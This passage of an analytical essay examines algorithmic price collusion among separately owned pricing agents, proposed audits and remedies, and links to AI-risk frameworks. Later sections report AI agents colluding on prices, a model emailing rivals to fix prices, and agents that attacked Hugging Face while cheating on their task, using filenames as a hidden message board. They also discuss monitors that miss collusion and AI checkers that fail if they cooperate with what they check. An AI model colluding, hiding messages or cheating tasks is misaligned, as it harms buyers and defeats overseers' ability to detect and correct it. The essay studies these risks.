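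Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that developers run their full set of tests before deployment. The most revealing test compares how an agent behaves with its usual partner and with an unfamiliar one. An authority would need both competitors' software to run this test, and an agent may not have a usual partner before deployment.

The approach suits agents that respond to competitors' prices. A bandit that never receives those prices has no response to test, but an authority could instead ban design flaws such as failing to update the estimates for unused prices. Language models would be harder to test because a change in the seller's instructions can change the price. The authority would have to test the instructions too, and repeat the tests whenever the developer updated the model. It would also need a new law with broader powers than the Senate bill, which requires a description of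 the software but not a copy.

### Auditing a seller's regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that uses a seller's price and sales records instead of its code. An auditor estimates the seller's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by consistently replacing each price it charged with another. A seller with low regret passes. If every seller in a market has low regret, prices should be close to competitive.

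It is hard to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it rarely charged, so its software has to choose some prices at random and record the probability of each choice. If it charges 1.62 in a random 2 percent of periods, the auditor can count each of those periods fifty times to get an unbiased estimate of what the seller would have sold by charging 1.62 in every period on record.

The audit requires random choices. An auditor who just fitted a demand curve to the sales records of Hansen, Misra and Pai's bandits would repeat the software's mistake and conclude that a seller charging the monopoly price had no regret.

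The usual pair of Q-learning sellers would fail the audit if the auditor knew their costs. Each earns 0.322 per period at a price of 1.78, but could have earned 0.354 by charging 1.62 while its competitor's prices stayed the same. This lost profit is the seller's regret. Because an auditor often doesn't know a seller's cost, Hartline, Long and Zhang would pass a seller whose regret is low at some plausible cost. In the logit market, 1.78 would be the competitive price if both sellers had a unit cost of 1.35. If the auditor can't rule out that cost, both sellers pass while charging far more than the competitive price at their true cost. A seller would find it harder to hide its true cost in a market with changing demand, because a single false cost would have to fit all its prices.

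Some sellers would pass even if the auditor knew their costs. For example, a learning algorithm facing a static competitor with high prices would pass, though the static competitor would fail. The right result for a slow online pharmacy is less clear. In Brown and MacKay's example, the slow seller charges 1.50 and earns 1.125. It appears to have regret because it could have earned 1.27 by charging 1.125 if the fast seller's price had stayed at 1.25. But the fast seller would respond at once, and the gain would disappear. Whether the slow seller passes therefore depends on whether its price experiments last long enough for its competitor to react.

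The audit could also punish honest mistakes. A shopkeeper who sets a high price and forgets about it has regret, and so does one who sells cheaply to attract new customers. An authority could protect the second shopkeeper by counting only the profit that sellers miss by not charging less. A competition authority with access to the records could audit one seller at a time, but a law would first have to make sellers experiment and keep those records, which small shops might find expensive.

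### Steering buyers towards cheaper sellers

Online marketplaces can encourage price competition without inspecting sellers' software. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that show buyers the cheaper sellers first, or show only those sellers. Under these rules, a price cut attracts more customers, so undercutting is more profitable.

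If buyers see only the cheapest seller, two slightly different products compete as if they were identical. By the formula from Ivaldi and colleagues, a grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price in this case if the discount factor is at least 0.5, compared with 0.39 in the ordinary logit market. The simulated sellers' discount factor is usually 0.95, which is still high enough to sustain collusion.

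Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest therefore also considered a rule that depends on past prices. A seller that cuts its price wins the prominent position and keeps an advantage in later periods as long as it doesn't raise its price again. Suppose two sellers charge 10 and one cuts to 9. Under a rule based only on current prices, its competitor can win back all the customers by charging 8. If the marketplace requires a challenger to be at least 3 cheaper, the competitor has to charge 6. This makes retaliation expensive, so the seller that cut its price keeps its customers for longer.

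They proved that rules of this kind can lower prices even when sellers are extremely patient and trying to collude. In their simulations with Q-learning sellers, the simple rule was less reliable because the agents could still divide the profit by taking turns winning customers. The rule based on past prices disrupted this and led to low prices.

Steering buyers to cheaper sellers might not work as well on software that fails to notice profitable price cuts. In the simulations by Asker and colleagues, the cheaper seller already took the whole market, yet the simplest agents still settled at a price of 8.34. On Amazon, resetting rules can raise prices even though the Buy Box favours cheap offers. A penalty for raising prices would make resets less attractive, but it would also hurt a seller whose costs had gone up.

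Buyers also lose something when they see fewer products. In the logit market, a buyer who sees both sellers at 1.78 has a surplus of 0.443. A buyer who sees only one seller is better off than that if its price is below about 1.60. The price would have to fall to about 1.30 to give the buyer as much surplus as two competing sellers would.

The marketplace would enforce the rule, and it may have little incentive to. If it takes a percentage of each sale, it earns about 6 percent more when both sellers charge 1.78 than when they charge the competitive price, because the higher price more than offsets the lost sales. Lower prices would have to attract enough new shoppers to replace the lost commission. Petrol stations and landlords don't sell through a single marketplace, although a price comparison app could steer some of their customers.

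### Breaking up trained pairs

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen Q-learning agents with new partners, most of the price increase disappeared. This suggests that an authority could lower prices by making firms retrain their agents or by making it easier for new sellers to enter the market. It wouldn't have to prove punishment or even explain why prices are high.

The remedy may not last if the agents keep learning. The re-paired agents in the 2020 study regained much of their profit after tens of thousands of periods. If agents set one price a minute, 40,000 periods take about four weeks, so an authority might have to order retraining every month.

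Restarting the agents from an empty table would delay the return of high prices, since they would have to discover them again. It would also erase what the agents had learned about demand, and real customers would face almost random prices while the agents experimented. If both firms retrained on the same day, they would recreate the simultaneous start that critics considered unrealistic in the original simulations. Staggered dates might work better, but researchers would need to test this.

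Entry has fewer drawbacks because it gives customers another seller and disrupts coordination between the two existing sellers. In the 2020 experiment, the profit gain fell when there was a third seller, and also when one seller entered and left at random. But an authority can't order a firm to enter a market, and the new seller's software may also learn to charge high prices.

Disruption would do little to lower the prices of sellers whose high prices don't depend on a particular partner. GPT-4 sellers were charging high prices within 300 periods of first meeting. The agents that Frick trained with proximal policy optimisation charged high prices whatever their competitor did. When Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn let Q-learning agents see only their own last price, the agents kept charging high prices after a change of partner.

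Retraining also raises a legal problem. An American court could order it after finding a violation, or a firm could agree to it in a settlement, as RealPage agreed to limits on its training data. But two firms using separate agents may not have broken the law, in which case a court would have no violation to remedy.

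## What the cases show about harm from many separately owned systems

The table compares the main cases. The simulations and the theorem assume separate ownership, meaning that each program works only for its own seller's profit.

| Case | Simulated or real | Separate owners | Separate software | Contact between sellers | Owners planned high prices | What keeps prices high | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
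| Q-learning sellers (Calvano and colleagues) | Simulated | Assumed | Yes, same algorithm | None | No | Disputed: simple price cuts lose money, and neither agent tries better ones | Profit gain of 85% |
| Bandit sellers (Hansen, Misra and Pai) | Simulated | Assumed | Yes, same algorithm | None | No | Price experiments fall into step | Median price up to 0.75, against a competitive 0.40 |
| Learner and static seller (Arunachaleswaran and colleagues) | Theorem | Assumed | Yes, different algorithms | None | Not necessarily | One seller's fixed plan makes a high price the other's best choice | Average price 74% of the monopoly price under the best plan |
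| GPT-4 sellers (Fish and colleagues) | Simulated | Assumed | Copies of one model | None | No | Unclear, perhaps avoidance of price wars | Profit gain of 55% or more |
| Vending machines (Andon Labs) | Simulated | Assumed | Mostly different models | Email | No | Agreements, some soon broken | Not measured |
| German petrol stations (Assad and colleagues) | Real | Yes | Unknown | None known | Unknown | Perhaps fast matching of price cuts | Margins up 36% in small markets where every station adopted |
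| Online pharmacies (Brown and MacKay) | Real | Yes | Probably | None known | Unknown | Slow shops can count on fast ones to follow | Prices up 5.2%, estimated with a model |
| Resetting sellers on Amazon (Musolff) | Real | Yes | Different rules, perhaps one vendor | None known | Yes, the resetting seller | Price cycles | Market prices up 11.4% |
| Apartments (Calder-Wang and Kim) | Real | Yes | No | Private data sent to a vendor | Alleged | Clients of one vendor seem to price jointly | Rents up about $25 a month, estimated with a model |
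| Atlantic City hotels | Real | Yes | No | Pooled private data, allegedly | Alleged | Shared recommendations, allegedly | Not established |

### The argument and its premises

These cases suggest an argument about AI systems in general:

1. Different principals each delegate pricing to a system of their own.
2. Each system does what its principal asked.
3. Without communication or a plan, prices settle above the competitive level.
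4. Buyers, who delegated nothing, lose.

Therefore, checking each system against its owner's wishes does not rule out harm.

One case that meets all four premises is enough for this conclusion. A claim that such harm is common would need evidence from many real markets.

The apartment and hotel cases don't satisfy the first premise, because competitors used the same program and managers could refuse its recommendations. The German petrol stations may not satisfy it either, since many could have bought their software from one vendor. The online pharmacies are the clearest real example of separate systems, because they changed their prices at such different speeds that they are unlikely to have shared a program.

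Whether a system did what its owner asked depends on the request. If the owner wanted the highest possible profit, most Q-learning agents failed. In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, only 124 of 2,048 agents were playing an exact best response to their partner. An owner who only wanted to earn more than under competition would usually have been satisfied. The learner and the static seller meet even the standard of highest possible profit, because neither could earn more by switching to another algorithm.

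The vending-machine cartels are a poor fit. Owners presumably want their agents to obey the law, so someone checking whether an agent had acted as its owner wished could find the violation in its emails. In one of these simulations, Claude Opus 4.6 directly proposed common prices to its rivals, so its price coordination isn't evidence that prices rise without communication. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) nonetheless cites it as an example of collusion that arises "organically from optimization dynamics".

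The third premise holds for only some software. Two no-swap-regret learners end up at competitive prices, as do memoryless agents that update their estimates for every price. Among the real cases, the pharmacies come closest to meeting the premise, but their price increase is only a model's estimate. The German increase was measured, but nobody outside the industry knows what the station owners intended or whether they shared a vendor. On Amazon, the sellers who reset their prices had a plan, and repricing software as a whole probably lowered prices.

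So none of the real markets clearly meets every premise. The conclusion about inspection doesn't depend on them, because the simulations and the theorem provide counterexamples. But anyone who claims that customers are paying for this kind of harm today needs an example of a real market that meets every premise.

Buyers lose in nearly all these cases, though Zhao and Berman's simulated sellers passed on savings when they coordinated on advertising as well as price. The buyers in these cases delegated nothing, but that may change. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a market in which many consumers use shopping agents. When one seller cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it. The seller responds to the rush by charging more, and the agents move on to the next seller. Shopping agents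 would make undercutting more profitable, but they could also make prices unstable.

### What software adds to tacit collusion

Human managers who watch each other's prices can also meet the argument's premises without any software, as those at the Swedish petrol chains that followed a price leader within the hour may have done. Economists explained tacit collusion long before any program learned to set prices, and the law mostly tolerates it. Pricing agents could therefore be seen as a new tool for an existing practice.

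People can also collude tacitly, but software may do so in more settings. Four Q-learning agents could keep prices high, which groups of four people seldom did in laboratory markets, although some experiments found little difference between software and people. A clearer difference is that sellers using bandit algorithms reached high prices without any information about their rivals, whereas people who collude tacitly know which rivals they are watching.

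Software also makes the cause harder to find. An investigator can ask a manager why a shop never undercut its competitor, but the owner of a learning agent may not know why the agent didn't. Reid and colleagues add that language models can start to coordinate even when no principal told them to, and without sending messages that a monitor could read.

None of this proves that software makes tacit collusion more common in practice. The German study is the best evidence that it does, and the overall fall in prices on Amazon is evidence against it.

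### A harm that pays the owners

The sellers got the profit they wanted, but buyers paid higher prices. A factory that pollutes a river also benefits its owner while harming other people, and nobody would call this a fault in its machines. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality. If high prices are just another externality, they seem to be a matter for competition policy, with little relevance to delegating work to AI.

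They are an externality, and successful delegation is already part of the second premise. The argument's further point is that successful delegation isn't enough to prevent harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough". The paper uses "alignment" to mean that a system acts according to its principal's values and preferences. It notes that some writers use the word more broadly, to require that the system also do good. In that sense, an agent that overcharges customers might count as misaligned. But the broader definition would not help an agent like the bandit seller, which sees only its own profits and can't tell whether its price is above the competitive level.

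Collusion also differs from pollution in how it can be inspected. An inspector can measure a factory's waste at its own pipe. The audited Q-learning agents set high prices mainly when paired with the partners they had trained with, so someone who examined one agent without its partner could easily have missed the harm.

Who loses also matters, because the losers have a reason to fix the problem. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The owners of such agents would soon notice that their work wasn't getting done and would have a good reason to agree on limits, whereas sellers who profit from collusion have no such reason. Reid and colleagues conclude that a marketplace's rules would have to require all sellers to monitor their agents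 for collusion, since few would do so voluntarily.

### Whether the high prices would last

If high prices depend on mistakes, such as the Q-learning agents' failure to try profitable plans, then AI progress should solve the problem, because better software would find such plans and bring prices down.

This objection seems largely right about the Q-learning pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the pairs have reached a "self-confirming equilibrium". Each agent's estimates are accurate for the prices it encounters. Its estimates for other prices may be wrong, and it never corrects them because it never tries those prices. An owner could end this at any time by installing a program that plans several periods ahead. Until then customers pay the high price, and an owner who is happy with the profits may not look for a better program.

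The objection doesn't work for every case in the table. The slow pharmacy in Brown and MacKay's model would lose money by buying faster software, and the static seller would lose money by switching to a learning algorithm like its competitor's. More capable agents might also discover true reward-punishment schemes, which require the kind of planning that the Q-learning agents lacked.

Hammond and colleagues expect agents with a shared goal to get better at working together as AI improves, but they warn that collusion could also get worse. Pricing experiments don't yet show a clear trend. With the same instructions, GPT-5.2 sellers earned less than GPT-4 sellers had, partly because some GPT-5.2 prices were uneven or too high. Buyers still paid far more than the competitive price.

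### Copies of one model

Two shops that take advice from the same language model have in effect hired the same adviser, so one could object that their systems aren't separate and that the GPT-4 case belongs with the apartment and hotel cases. Anthropic provides more evidence of how alike copies of the same model can be. When it asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several of them, in more than one run, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

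The similarity could keep prices high even without the threat of punishment. Hammond and colleagues discuss agents that reason that their copies will probably make the same choice they do, which philosophers study as evidential decision theory. Suppose two copies both charge 1.925 in the standard logit market. An agent that treats its rival's price as fixed calculates that cutting its own to 1.66 would raise its profit from 0.337 to 0.412. An agent that expects its copy to make the same cut predicts that its profit would fall to 0.293, so it leaves its price unchanged. It would choose the monopoly price even if the sellers set prices only once and had no later chance to punish a cut.

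It isn't clear that language models set prices this way. Similarity can also undermine cooperation, as it did when Anthropic's agents all defected at once in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But if copies reason like this, they could keep prices high without communicating, using memory or making mistakes.

The argument requires separate owners who each judge their own system, and two shops that use the same model fit that description. It can also be made with different designs, by replacing the GPT-4 sellers with either the learner and the static seller or Lee's markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers, which had the highest profit gain of the 11 combinations.

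Copies of a model are also easier to test in one respect, because the developer can have them compete against each other before release. Few developers seem to publish such tests. According to Anderson, Vending-Bench Arena is the only multi-agent evaluation in AI companies' system cards, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5.

### Three accounts of AI risk

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) classifies delegation by the number of people and AI systems involved. In "single/single" delegation, one person or organisation relies on one system. In "multi/multi" delegation, several people or organisations rely on several systems, as competing sellers do. ARCHES predicts that soon after one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, others will want to share control of it or build their own. It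 warns that progress on single/single delegation can do harm because developers may release many systems before anyone has studied how they interact.

The guarantees for Q-learning and UCB hold for a single learner, but not when two sellers use the same method to set prices against each other.

Critch and Krueger's own example is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the trading algorithms of competing firms contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices. The crash was obvious within minutes and hurt some of the firms that had deployed the algorithms. High prices from tacit collusion can go unnoticed for years, and they benefit the firms that charge them, so the two problems need different safeguards.

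Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object to dividing AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. They add structural risks, which come from the incentives and environment that technology creates. Changing the behaviour of one person or firm would often leave such a risk about the same. The article doesn't discuss pricing software, and its closest example is the possibility that AI will favour large companies and lead to monopolies.

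Pricing only partly fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's description. In Asker and colleagues' market, either owner could remove most of the harm by installing better software, but has no reason to. In Collina and colleagues' model, prices can stay high even after one of ten sellers goes back to setting its prices by hand. Both markets need a change in incentives, the remedy Zwetsloot and Dafoe favour.

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and call markets the "quintessential case" of collusion between agents with partly opposed interests. In their case study of German petrol stations, they report that margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two stations and by 9 percent across all markets with competitors. These figures come from a 2020 draft of the study by Assad and colleagues. Hammond and colleagues also write that the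 results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted to collude. The data don't support so strong a claim, because many stations may have used fixed rules.

Reid and colleagues give the newer figure of 36 percent but leave out that margins rose only where every station in the market had adopted the software. They also state that the algorithms had no explicit communication channels, although the stations may have shared a vendor. These errors make the German case look like stronger evidence of independent collusion than it is, but they don't affect the argument from simulations.

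### From high prices to catastrophic harm

Critch and Krueger are concerned with human extinction, which is a far greater harm than high petrol prices. To argue from high prices to extinction, one would have to add that the harm can grow enormously, that people could not reverse it, and that institutions would fail to stop it in time.

In most pricing cases, the monopoly price limits the harm. A seller that charges more than that loses profit, because too many customers buy nothing. Badly designed software can exceed the monopoly price, as some of Lee's language models did, but then its owners lose money too. Small overcharges across many markets could still add up to a very large sum.

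This limit exists only because the sellers need customers. Critch and Krueger describe an economy in which companies run by AI mine, manufacture and trade mostly with each other. People would no longer have anything these companies needed, so refusing to buy would not restrain them. The companies' pollution or use of resources could then threaten human survival even though no single developer had planned it. The pricing cases are not evidence that such an economy will develop, but they show why losing bargaining power would be so serious, because that power limits the price even a monopolist can charge.

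The pricing cases don't show irreversibility either. Critch and Krueger use the word "prepotent" for AI that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that people couldn't stop even if they all agreed to try. Sellers can switch off their pricing agents whenever they like. Customers who overpaid may never get their money back, but later prices can be lower. The flash crash was also reversible. Reid and colleagues note that it wiped about $1 trillion off American shares only temporarily.

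There is some evidence that institutions respond slowly when each firm's conduct looks lawful and the harm is hard to measure. Pricing software spread among German petrol stations in 2017, the first draft of the best-known study appeared in 2020, and the European Commission was still reviewing pricing algorithms in 2026. Most of the new American laws cover shared programs and would not apply to two separate learning agents.

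We can learn less from these cases about how governments would respond to an emergency. Governments may be slow to regulate tacit collusion because some lawyers think it should be legal, whereas few people would defend a catastrophe. But even successful responses can take a long time. Critch and Krueger's example of effective cooperation is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that banned the chemicals damaging the ozone layer, which came 14 years after scientists discovered the problem.

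The best-placed institution may also lack a reliable way to detect the harm. Reid and colleagues imagine an online marketplace where monitoring of the agents' written reasoning shows that they have stopped undercutting each other, and the sellers withdraw the agents. But the GPT-4 sellers' plans hardly ever mentioned price wars, so monitoring them could easily miss the problem. As a backup, the marketplace looks for matching price rises and suspends the agents involved. This might catch more colluding agents, but it would also catch competitors whose costs had risen at the same time.

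Pricing is more directly relevant to the methods developers use to keep advanced AI under control. Hammond and colleagues point out that many of these methods use one AI system to check another and would fail if the two cooperated. They cite Eric Drexler's argument that developers can prevent such cooperation by restricting the systems' communication, designs, training data and goals. Restricting communication alone may not be enough, since the bandit sellers could not communicate and still reached prices that benefited both. But a developer that owns both the monitor and the system it checks can change their rewards and test them together, which the owner of one pricing agent usually cannot do with a competitor's.

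The most serious multi-agent incidents so far differed from the pricing cases. Anderson describes how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, using filenames as a hidden message board. These agents had one owner, they sent each other messages, and many were probably already looking for ways to cheat on their task. Blocking their messages or examining the agents one at a time might have helped. But two pricing agents that have never exchanged a message have none to block, and each may look harmless until someone tests them together.
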